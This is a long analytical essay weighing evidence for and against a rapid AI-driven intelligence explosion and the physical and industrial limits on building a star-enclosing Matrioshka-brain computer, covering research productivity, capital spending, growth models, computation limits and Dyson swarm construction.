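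Hundreds of companies aiming at the same published target would produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart for as long as the target was affordable and physically possible. A line that stays straight for decades is therefore weaker evidence of a deep law than enthusiasts often suggest. The industry stopped updating its international roadmap for chips after the edition it published in 2016.

It also weakens arguments that extend the trend in chips to other technologies, which have rarely had such a schedule. Nordmann's example is a brain-computer interface that let people send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute four years later. Enthusiasts extrapolated that such interfaces would reach the speed of speech by 2020. They ignored the intense concentration each bit demanded, which faster electronics would not reduce.

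### Eighteen researchers for one

Keeping to the schedule took more and more work. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity halves every thirteen years in the American economy, and found that it fell faster in chips. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of the technology divided by the number of people working to improve it. For the growth rate they used Moore's law, which comes to about 35 per cent a year. For the number of people they used "effective researchers", calculated by dividing the total research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly skilled workers.

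By this measure, each doubling of chip density took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Since density grew at a steady rate, research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. The figure is rough because much of the spending went on other improvements, such as better processor designs. But productivity still fell unless the measure overstates the growth in researchers by a factor of 18 or more.

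In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosopher's case against runaway growth in machine intelligence, Thorstad (2024) calls the situation unsustainable. If research productivity kept falling at the same rate, the fifty doublings to Bradbury's Matrioshka brain would need about 800 times as many researchers at the end of the century as at the start. A research force of 100,000 would have to grow to 80 million. An industry can recruit for a while from other work and from countries that are getting richer, but the world's population is growing by less than 1 per cent a year. Human researchers alone could perhaps keep up the old rate of doubling for another decade or two.

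Chips kept improving at the exponential rate of Moore's law despite falling research productivity, because research effort also grew exponentially. The finding therefore counts against a forecast only if that effort will stop growing.

### Spending that outgrows the world

Total computing capacity can grow much faster than chips improve if buyers spend more on them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing capacity each year, the remaining factor of about 2.5 has to come from other sources, mainly higher spending.

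In October 2026, Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total, at most $740 billion, is about 1.8 times the four companies' 2025 spending, which Tom's Hardware put at about $410 billion. The table continues that growth rate, with world output starting at roughly $124 trillion in 2026 and rising by 5 per cent a year, inflation included.

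| Year | Four companies' spending, trillions of dollars | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.74 | 0.6% |
| 2028 | 2.4 | 1.8% |
| 2030 | 7.9 | 5% |
| 2031 | 14 | 9% |
| 2032 | 26 | 15% |

Spending would pass 10 per cent of world output in 2032, or in 2031 if output stayed at its present level. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery, and all the companies run ordinary cloud services. But if only half of it were, AI spending would still pass 10 per cent in 2033, only a year later.

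Ten per cent is not a hard limit. The world invests about a quarter of its output, so the four companies could in principle reach ten per cent by crowding out a great deal of investment in housing, roads and factories. But if their spending kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would exceed the output of the whole world by 2036, so that growth must end within a decade unless the economy starts to grow far faster. It could end much sooner for other reasons, such as local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

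Defenders answer that AI will speed up economic growth, and that the extra output will pay for more chips. This loop already operates within AI companies, which fund new data centres with revenue and investors' money. It is hard to see in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

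A slowdown in spending would not stop AI from improving. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizons, and more computing for the rest. At the doubling time of 131 days METR has measured since 2023, algorithms alone would double the horizon about every 285 days. That is still very fast, but this figure assumes algorithms would improve just as quickly without more computing to test them on.

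### When AI does the research

The defenders' strongest reply is that AI will supply the researchers. If each improvement in AI adds to the research force, ideas can become harder to find and progress can still speed up. Ord starts from a standard equation in the economics of growth:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, measured as the research labour that each unit of computing supplies. *L* is total research labour, and *δ* sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed human staff, *L* is constant, and any *β* above zero makes *A* grow more slowly than exponentially.

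Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Total labour is the amount of computing *C* multiplied by its efficiency *A*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

so the feedback exponent *r* is 1 + *λ* − *β*. Even with a fixed amount of computing, growth is faster than exponential if *λ* is larger than *β*. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research force, which speeds up discovery by a factor of 2^*λ*, but it also makes further proportional gains harder by a factor of 2^*β*. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, *r* is 1.1. If *β* is 0.7 instead, *r* is 0.9. In the earlier example, this was the difference between 29 years and 864 years for fifty doublings.

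Ord adds that the model describes a growing number of equally able researchers rather than more intelligent ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

The history of chips is more favourable to the defenders than an 18-fold fall in research productivity suggests. When growth is steady, the ratio *λ*/*β* equals the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives a ratio of roughly 5. The fall in productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion, provided that each doubling of density also doubles the research force. Human researchers never multiplied in that way, and although AI researchers might, they would still have to wait for someone to build the new chip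 factories, which sets a minimum for Ord's generation time.

Software needs no new factories, so most of the recent work is about whether algorithms alone could keep the feedback going. This would not lead directly to a star-sized computer, because better algorithms get more out of a computer without adding hardware. The hope is that the resulting AI would then design the chips, factories and power stations much faster than people could.

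For software, the estimated returns ratio is close to the threshold of 1. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives a ratio of 1.07, so doubling the research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill.

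| Estimate | Software | Returns ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1. The answer also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts staff, but laboratories' computing has also been growing. If total effort has tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same efficiency figure gives a ratio of 0.84.

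Tadepalli also argues that improving efficiency isn't enough for an explosion. In Ord's model, enough poor researchers can replace any good one, as if some number of first-year students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore treats research as a collection of tasks and separates efficiency from capability, the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go, and if only capability improves, the same amount of computing has to cover more and more tasks.

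Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. On that basis, capability passes its threshold easily, with a ratio of 3.45. This estimate seems generous because it assumes that length is what makes research hard for AI, whereas the systems METR tested did much worse on tasks that call for judgement.

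When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, 49 per cent of the draws produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The more useful finding is that the outcome depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

Cunningham and colleagues test the feedback differently, using Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Recent systems score about 16 points higher than one from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as staff at the AI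 company Anthropic estimated, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but is getting stronger.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those brought a gain of about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and research also depends on computing, which doesn't become four times as plentiful when engineers work faster.

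### Evidence from inside the laboratories

AI now does a good deal of AI research. In 2025 a leading example was AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

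Controlled tasks give firmer evidence. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 its best model made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

In another project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

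Judgement about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 cases in which a researcher had chosen a wrong direction and asked its models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated the model's choice above the researcher's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. Since all the cases were human mistakes, the result doesn't show that the models have better judgement than researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, though it also relies on Claude as the judge.

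Anthropic has a commercial interest in these models' reputation, but its account also includes evidence against a runaway process. People still choose the goals and decide which results to trust. The company replies that great insights are rare in AI, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that its models now do this well. If so, AI can speed up research a great deal before it has good judgement. It is less clear that AI can keep speeding up research, because the work left to people becomes the constraint.

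### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad criticizes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that a claim of such sustained growth is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have supplied very little. He doesn't say such growth is impossible.

Thorstad makes this point well against the philosopher David Chalmers, who held that more intelligent designers always produce proportionally more intelligent machines. Chalmers's main evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person, designed a computer, while the average person did not. Thorstad replies that one example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's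 contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

Defenders now have better evidence than Turing had. When measured returns are near the threshold, predicting an explosion is no longer a wild guess, and a low starting probability is harder to justify. But the evidence still covers only a few years, and Thorstad's point about later rounds of improvement applies to it too.

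He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest are found first. Besides Moore's law, he cites drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI would not help, he says, because the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers. He is right, but the growth models already include this difficulty as *β*, as he acknowledges. He says that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds, but so does the growth of the research force. To rule out an explosion, he would have to show that *β* is or will become larger than *λ*, and the drug figures don't show this for AI.

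Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow, the whole process is only ten times as fast. In Tadepalli's model, the limit depends on how well progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of research tasks without limit and all the human researchers move to the remaining 10 per cent. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, total research rises tenfold. With Tadepalli's middle estimate of how far tasks can replace one another, it rises more than 350-fold. The limit also rises as AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks, so a bottleneck stops an explosion only if it remains unautomated for long enough.

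Physical limits, another of his objections, must eventually end any such growth, but they could be very far away. Ord lists several limits that might come sooner. Even the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same computer, and training data may lack much of what a system would need to learn.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in fifty years, and he doubts anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent as they were. He invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially.

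METR has since published one, although hours of work are not a measure of intelligence either. A more basic problem is that a straight line on one scale can be an exponential on another, as with chess ratings. Epoch AI's index, for example, rises by roughly equal steps each time computing is multiplied by the same factor, so Thorstad could call its growth linear. But if each step makes researchers 9 per cent more productive, the gains compound. The feedback depends on how much research a better system gets done, which can be measured without a unit of intelligence.

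### Whether scarce computing would stall the feedback

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If ideas multiply but the computing power available to test them doesn't, a software explosion might stall almost at once. The outcome depends on whether cleverness can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or learn the same thing from smaller ones, but testing an idea may still require training a large model.

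Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express how well research labour can replace computing as an elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace computing well enough for an intelligence explosion to remain possible. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing limits total research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one easier, and in that case human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

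One estimate of the elasticity uses data from four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting elasticity is 2.58, which favours an explosion.

But the largest models also grew enormously, so each near-full-size experiment needed more and more computing. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

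The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and many of the wages are estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent. A different ratio wouldn't distort the result if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

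As a compromise, the 2025 essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives thinking a weight of 0.7 in producing research and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research spending in the American economy. As a rough check, multiplying the returns ratios by 0.7 lowers Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models to 1.3, still above the threshold, and Tadepalli's 1.07 to 0.75, below it. The labour share looks much smaller at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and a weight of one third would lower even the 1.89 to 0.63. The essay argues that AI could take over some of the work that now counts as a non-labour cost, so today's shares may understate the value of thinking.

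Some evidence also suggests that new algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training is 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Past progress may therefore have depended on ever larger computers, and could fade if they stopped growing. But researchers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them, and might have looked for different methods if the supply of computing power had been fixed.

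AI companies could learn much more about this than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress. Companies could more easily ask managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, a company that fills its data centres with AI researchers should expect little extra progress.

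## Measuring the distance from today's industry to a Matrioshka brain

The argument's fourth premise is that physics and industry leave room for growth until a computer surrounds a star. In his outline, Bradbury proposed starting from the laws of physics and then projecting how fast a civilisation would approach the limits they set. The limits are fairly easy to calculate, but the speed is much harder to project and depends on a trend that Moore's law doesn't measure.

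### What it costs to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out that erasing information always releases some heat. The Landauer limit is the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit at a given temperature:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K (27 °C), the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the same limit in older units, as 3.5 × 10¹³ bit operations per erg. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough to power about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. Caleb Scharf and Olaf Witkowski also arrive at about 10⁴⁷ in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023), for a slightly cooler computer that uses 90 per cent of the light.

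Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres*, makes two corrections. Heat radiation carries away a third more entropy (roughly, disorder) per joule than the simple formula gives, which allows more erasures. Starlight also brings in some entropy, which reduces the number of erasures by about 5 per cent at 300 K. Together, the corrections raise the figure to about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷, a small change for an estimate of this kind.

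Bradbury's own estimate, quoted in Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, was far lower, at roughly 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with about the mass of a large planet. Operations and erasures are different units, because multiplying two numbers on ordinary hardware erases many bits. If an operation erases about a thousand bits, which is reasonable for short numbers, the ceiling at 300 K is about 10⁴⁴ operations a second, and Bradbury's estimate is about 1 per cent of that.

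His comparison with human minds is less certain. Bostrom cites estimates of the brain's computing power from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. At the highest estimate, 10⁴² operations a second equal the computing power of 1.7 quadrillion human populations the size of 1999's, which falls within Bradbury's range. At the lowest, the same machine would equal a thousand times as many, which adds ten doublings to the fifty.

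The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything would not be bound by it. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), by the astronomer Brian Lacki, points out that any computation can in principle run in this reversible way. Wright replies that a reversible computer would still make errors, and that correcting them would also generate entropy. So 10⁴⁷ is a ceiling for ordinary computers, and nobody knows how far a reversible one could exceed it.

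### Limits that are much further away

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd asked how fast a one-kilogram computer could run. In quantum mechanics, the maximum rate at which a system can move from one distinct state to another is proportional to its energy. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, it could perform 4*mc*²/*h* operations a second, where *m* is its mass, *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant. *Molecular Electronics* gives this limit as about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

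One kilogram would then exceed the Sun's 10⁴⁷ erasures by a factor of about 4,000. The two limits are compatible because Lloyd counts changes of state, which need not use up energy, while Landauer's formula applies to erasures, which must. Lloyd's machine would have to run at hundreds of millions of degrees, and he compared it to a thermonuclear explosion.

Around 2000, a personal computer performed roughly ten billion operations a second, 135 doublings short of Lloyd's limit. At two years per doubling, reaching it would take 270 years; Lloyd gave a round figure of 250. He didn't expect the trend to last that long, and called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

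In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the cosmologists Krauss and Starkman derived a bound on computation from the expansion of the universe. Because the expansion is speeding up, distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy however long it survives. They concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years for any civilisation. At a doubling every 18 months, that is 400 doublings, or a factor of about 10¹²⁰. If each doubling took two years, the same bound would allow 800 years.

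Both bounds lie well beyond the fifty doublings needed to reach Bradbury's machine, so neither rules it out. They are also of little use for predicting when it might be built, because they don't depend on the speed of construction.

### Energy is a separate trend

Moore's law describes how densely engineers can pack components, and Kurzweil's version describes what computing costs. A Matrioshka brain also needs growth in the total energy people capture and the amount of rock they process, and the history of chips provides no evidence about either.

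Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, of power. If engineers reached the Landauer limit and used all of that power for computing, they would get 7 × 10³⁰ operations a second, assuming a thousand erasures per operation. That is 140 billion times less than Bradbury's figure. Better chips can't close that gap unless reversible computing works.

Today's chips also have limited room to improve. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 240,000 times the energy needed to erase a thousand bits at the Landauer limit. If an operation requires a thousand erasures, efficiency can double about 18 more times.

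The rest has to come from using more energy. The Sun's output is about 2 × 10¹³ times what humanity uses, so capturing all of it would take about 44 doublings. How long that takes depends on the growth rate.

| Growth in energy captured | Doubling time | Time to reach the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 per cent a year | 30 years | 1,350 years |
| 30 per cent a year | 2.6 years | 117 years |
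| 100 per cent a year | 1 year | 44 years |

The first rate is close to the world's average energy growth since the mid-1960s. The second matches the growth in how much computing a dollar buys in AI chips. Solar power has recently grown nearly that fast, but it is still a small part of total energy, which has grown far more slowly.

At the Landauer limit, Bradbury's machine would need less than 1 per cent of the Sun's output to perform 10⁴² operations a second. Using 1 per cent instead of the full output reduces the growth required by only seven doublings. If energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, reaching that level would still take more than 1,100 years.

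Waste heat would stop this growth on Earth long before the 44th doubling. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can shed only by radiating it into space. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If people released that much heat as well, the planet would have to radiate twice as much. Its absolute temperature would rise by about a fifth, bringing the average surface temperature to near 70 °C. Energy use would reach that level after fewer than 13 doublings, so at least 31 of the 44 would have to happen in space.

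Industry in space has barely begun. Wright estimated in 2023 that people had put very roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit. A complete shell around the Sun at Earth's distance would have an area of 2.8 × 10¹⁷ square kilometres, so the panel area would have to double about 61 times to match it.

### Taking Mercury apart

Defenders answer that machines could build more machines, which would make past growth irrelevant. In the best-known plan, from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), machines on Mercury would mine rock, launch it and make it into solar collectors, whose power would speed up the mining. The plan is an example of what *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by thequantummilkman, calls exploratory engineering, the study of designs that might be physically possible even though nobody has the technology yet.

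Armstrong, in *The far future of intelligent life*, lists the assumptions:

- The plan starts with one square kilometre of collectors on Mercury, which he thinks the whole world could put there in about 15 years if it wanted to.
- Turning rock into working collectors in orbit takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is usable.
- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, and a tenth of the energy spent on launching goes into lifting material off the planet.

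The growth rate follows from these numbers. A square kilometre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and yields 3 gigawatts of power. In five years, at one-tenth efficiency, that power lifts about 5 million tonnes of rock, half of it usable. If half of Mercury were spread evenly around the Sun at Mercury's distance, each square metre would weigh 3.9 kilograms, so the usable rock would make about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Six of these five-year rounds, each multiplying the collector area by 670, would surround the Sun in about thirty years.

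Sandberg gives a similar figure, about 40 years, in *What kinds of grand futures are there?*. The lower bound is the time the star needs to emit enough energy to pull the source planets apart, which is a matter of days. IFLScience's *Humanity could make our own Dyson swarm* puts the energy needed to pull Mercury apart at 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in 78 minutes. It also reports a longer estimate of 174 years.

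The thirty-year estimate depends on the factor of 670, which comes almost entirely from the energy needed for lifting. If mining, smelting and repairs used so much energy that each round only doubled the swarm, construction would take 55 rounds, or about 276 years. That would still be fast by historical standards, but nobody can choose between the two estimates without a working design.

Heat is a more serious problem for the thirty-year figure. If launching is 10% efficient and the losses occur on the planet, taking Mercury apart produces about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules of waste heat. Releasing that heat evenly over thirty years would raise the surface to about 8,000 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun. If the machines could tolerate 1,000 K, the planet would need about 120,000 years to radiate the heat away.

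Three advances might shorten this process. Launchers that were 99 per cent efficient would cut the 120,000 years to about 140. Collectors a thousand times lighter would need only a thousandth of the planet, and enormous radiators could carry some of the heat away. I see no law of physics that rules out any of these, but the quick timetable depends on at least one of them working.

Nobody has demonstrated the central step either, in which a set of machines makes complete copies of itself, including the chips, from raw rock without deliveries from Earth. The machines would have to do this for decades on a planet whose sunlit side reaches 430 °C, and find every necessary element in its crust.

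### Factories that double every year

A second route starts on Earth, with AI that can do most human work. Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages in *The industrial explosion*. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and robot factories using today's physical technology copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, very small machines build almost anything that physics permits. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

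AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates that industry would double every year. It uses input-output tables, which are the US government's accounts of what each industry buys from every other. If mines, power stations and factories worth a trillion dollars can produce another trillion dollars' worth of the same things in a year, with no workers to pay, industry doubles in a year. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about a similar estimate, the result holds even under heavy regulation.

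Robot production is growing more slowly so far. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production doubles about every three years. At that rate, 44 doublings would take 132 years. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise, but output can't grow much faster than the present trend until new factories open.

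The yearly estimate assumes that AI can run every kind of physical work, that owners reinvest most of the output instead of consuming it, and that governments let them. Forethought's interview defends the last two assumptions on the grounds that competition makes restraint unstable. Even if all three hold, the estimate covers only the beginning of the growth needed to build a Matrioshka brain. Within 13 years, at one doubling a year, industry would release as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. The other 31 doublings would take place in space, where there are no input-output data on industry. AI that had automated industry on Earth would probably be good at designing factories for space, but any figure for how fast those factories could double is a guess.

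### Colder shells need far more material

At the Landauer limit, halving a computer's temperature doubles the number of erasures it can perform per joule. But a colder shell has to be much larger to radiate the same power. The table shows shells that use the Sun's whole output and weigh 0.2 kilograms per square metre, which is what half of Mercury's mass would provide for a shell at 300 K.

| Temperature | Radius (Earth's distance from the Sun = 1) | Erasures a second | Material needed | Time for a signal to cross |
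|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | Half of Mercury | 29 minutes |
| 30 K | 170 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | Nearly one Jupiter | 2 days |
| 3 K | 17,000 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁹ | Eight Suns | 200 days |

This is a problem for Bradbury's design, whose last shell would be close to 3 K. A 3 K shell made from all the planets in the solar system would weigh 0.03 grams per square metre, less than a thousandth as much as kitchen foil. *Dyson Spheres* (2020), an earlier review by Wright, puts an ordinary warm sphere at around 1 per cent of the greatest possible computing rate, and the table shows why a builder might settle for that. Wright calculates that doubling the mass of a shell adds only about 20 per cent to its computing.

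The inner shells may not be worth building either. In Wright's analysis, a shell at temperature *T* that receives its power at a higher temperature *T*ᵢₙ can make a number of erasures proportional to 1/*T* − 1/*T*ᵢₙ. For an inner shell at *T*₁ and an outer one at *T*₂, around a star at *T*ₛ, the total is

(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*ₛ) + (1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁) = 1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*ₛ

The inner shell's temperature cancels out, so the outer shell alone could do all the computing. If the engines that power the computers are imperfect, inner shells reduce the total amount of computing.

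Nesting shells helps computers that run far above the Landauer limit, as today's do, if the energy they need per operation doesn't depend on temperature. Wright finds that five shells, from 1,000 K down to 10 K, could do work equal to 3.6 times the star's output, because each shell reuses the same energy. A single shell can't do work equal to more than the star's output. Bradbury's nested design therefore suits a civilisation whose computers are still quite inefficient.

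A signal would take 29 minutes to cross even the warmest shell, and a 4-gigahertz processor completes about 7 trillion cycles in that time. Because of this delay, the structure would work more like many computers exchanging messages than like one computer. The delay hardly matters for jobs that divide into separate parts, such as simulating many different molecules, but a calculation in which each step depends on the last would have to stay in one small region.

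### What searches for Dyson swarms have found

Astronomers have yet to confirm a Dyson swarm. They search, as Dyson suggested, for stars that are unusually bright in the infrared. Dust around a star has the same effect, so an infrared excess alone doesn't prove that a star has a swarm. According to Wright, only three space missions have surveyed the whole sky at the right wavelengths. Richard Carrigan carried out the first thorough search in 2009, and Matías Suazo and colleagues set the first limits on swarms around nearby stars in 2022. In 2024 Suazo's group picked out seven candidates among about five million stars, but other astronomers soon found that dusty galaxies in the background could explain some of them.

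Failure to find such structures is weak evidence that they are impossible. Intelligent life may be very rare, or may not want them. The surveys would also miss a very cold shell, because at 10 K it would emit mostly at wavelengths more than ten times the longest they observed well. Swarms may also not last long. Project Dyson (2026), a group planning such a swarm, reports Lacki's finding that collisions would destroy most unmaintained swarms within a few million years.

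If construction is easy, it is harder to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that civilisations in millions of galaxies could have reached us by now, and they argued that this makes the puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, harder to resolve. If a swarm takes only thirty years to build, the explanation must be almost entirely that potential builders are rare or uninterested.

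### Data centres in orbit

According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a notice by the American communications regulator, Elon Musk's SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. SpaceX described them as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the full power of its star. In February, when SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company xAI, Fortune (2026) quoted his aim of "scaling to make a sentient sun". He also wrote that data centres in space would pay for "self-growing bases on the Moon". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion* reports that he called AI in space "obviously the only way to scale" in the long term.

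The regulator approved the plan on 25 November. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports objections from Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, partly over the risk of collisions. According to Ziady's *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres*, the licence requires SpaceX to have one satellite in place by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and half a million by 2038. About 16,000 working satellites of all kinds are in space today. Before selling shares to the public in June, SpaceX warned investors that the plan relied on "unproven" technologies and might never be commercially viable.

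Even the complete network would be a very small first step. If each satellite ran on 100 kilowatts, about as much as the International Space Station's solar arrays provide, a million of them would use 100 gigawatts. That is half a per cent of the power humanity uses now, and it would have to double nearly 52 times to match the Sun's output.

The hardware in orbit is much smaller still. The startup Starcloud launched a single Nvidia H100 in 2025. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google launched a test satellite with four of its own AI chips on 1 October 2026 and plans a year of experiments. Information Age's *Pings in space* describes an early result, a haiku that an AI model on board wrote and sent to Earth.

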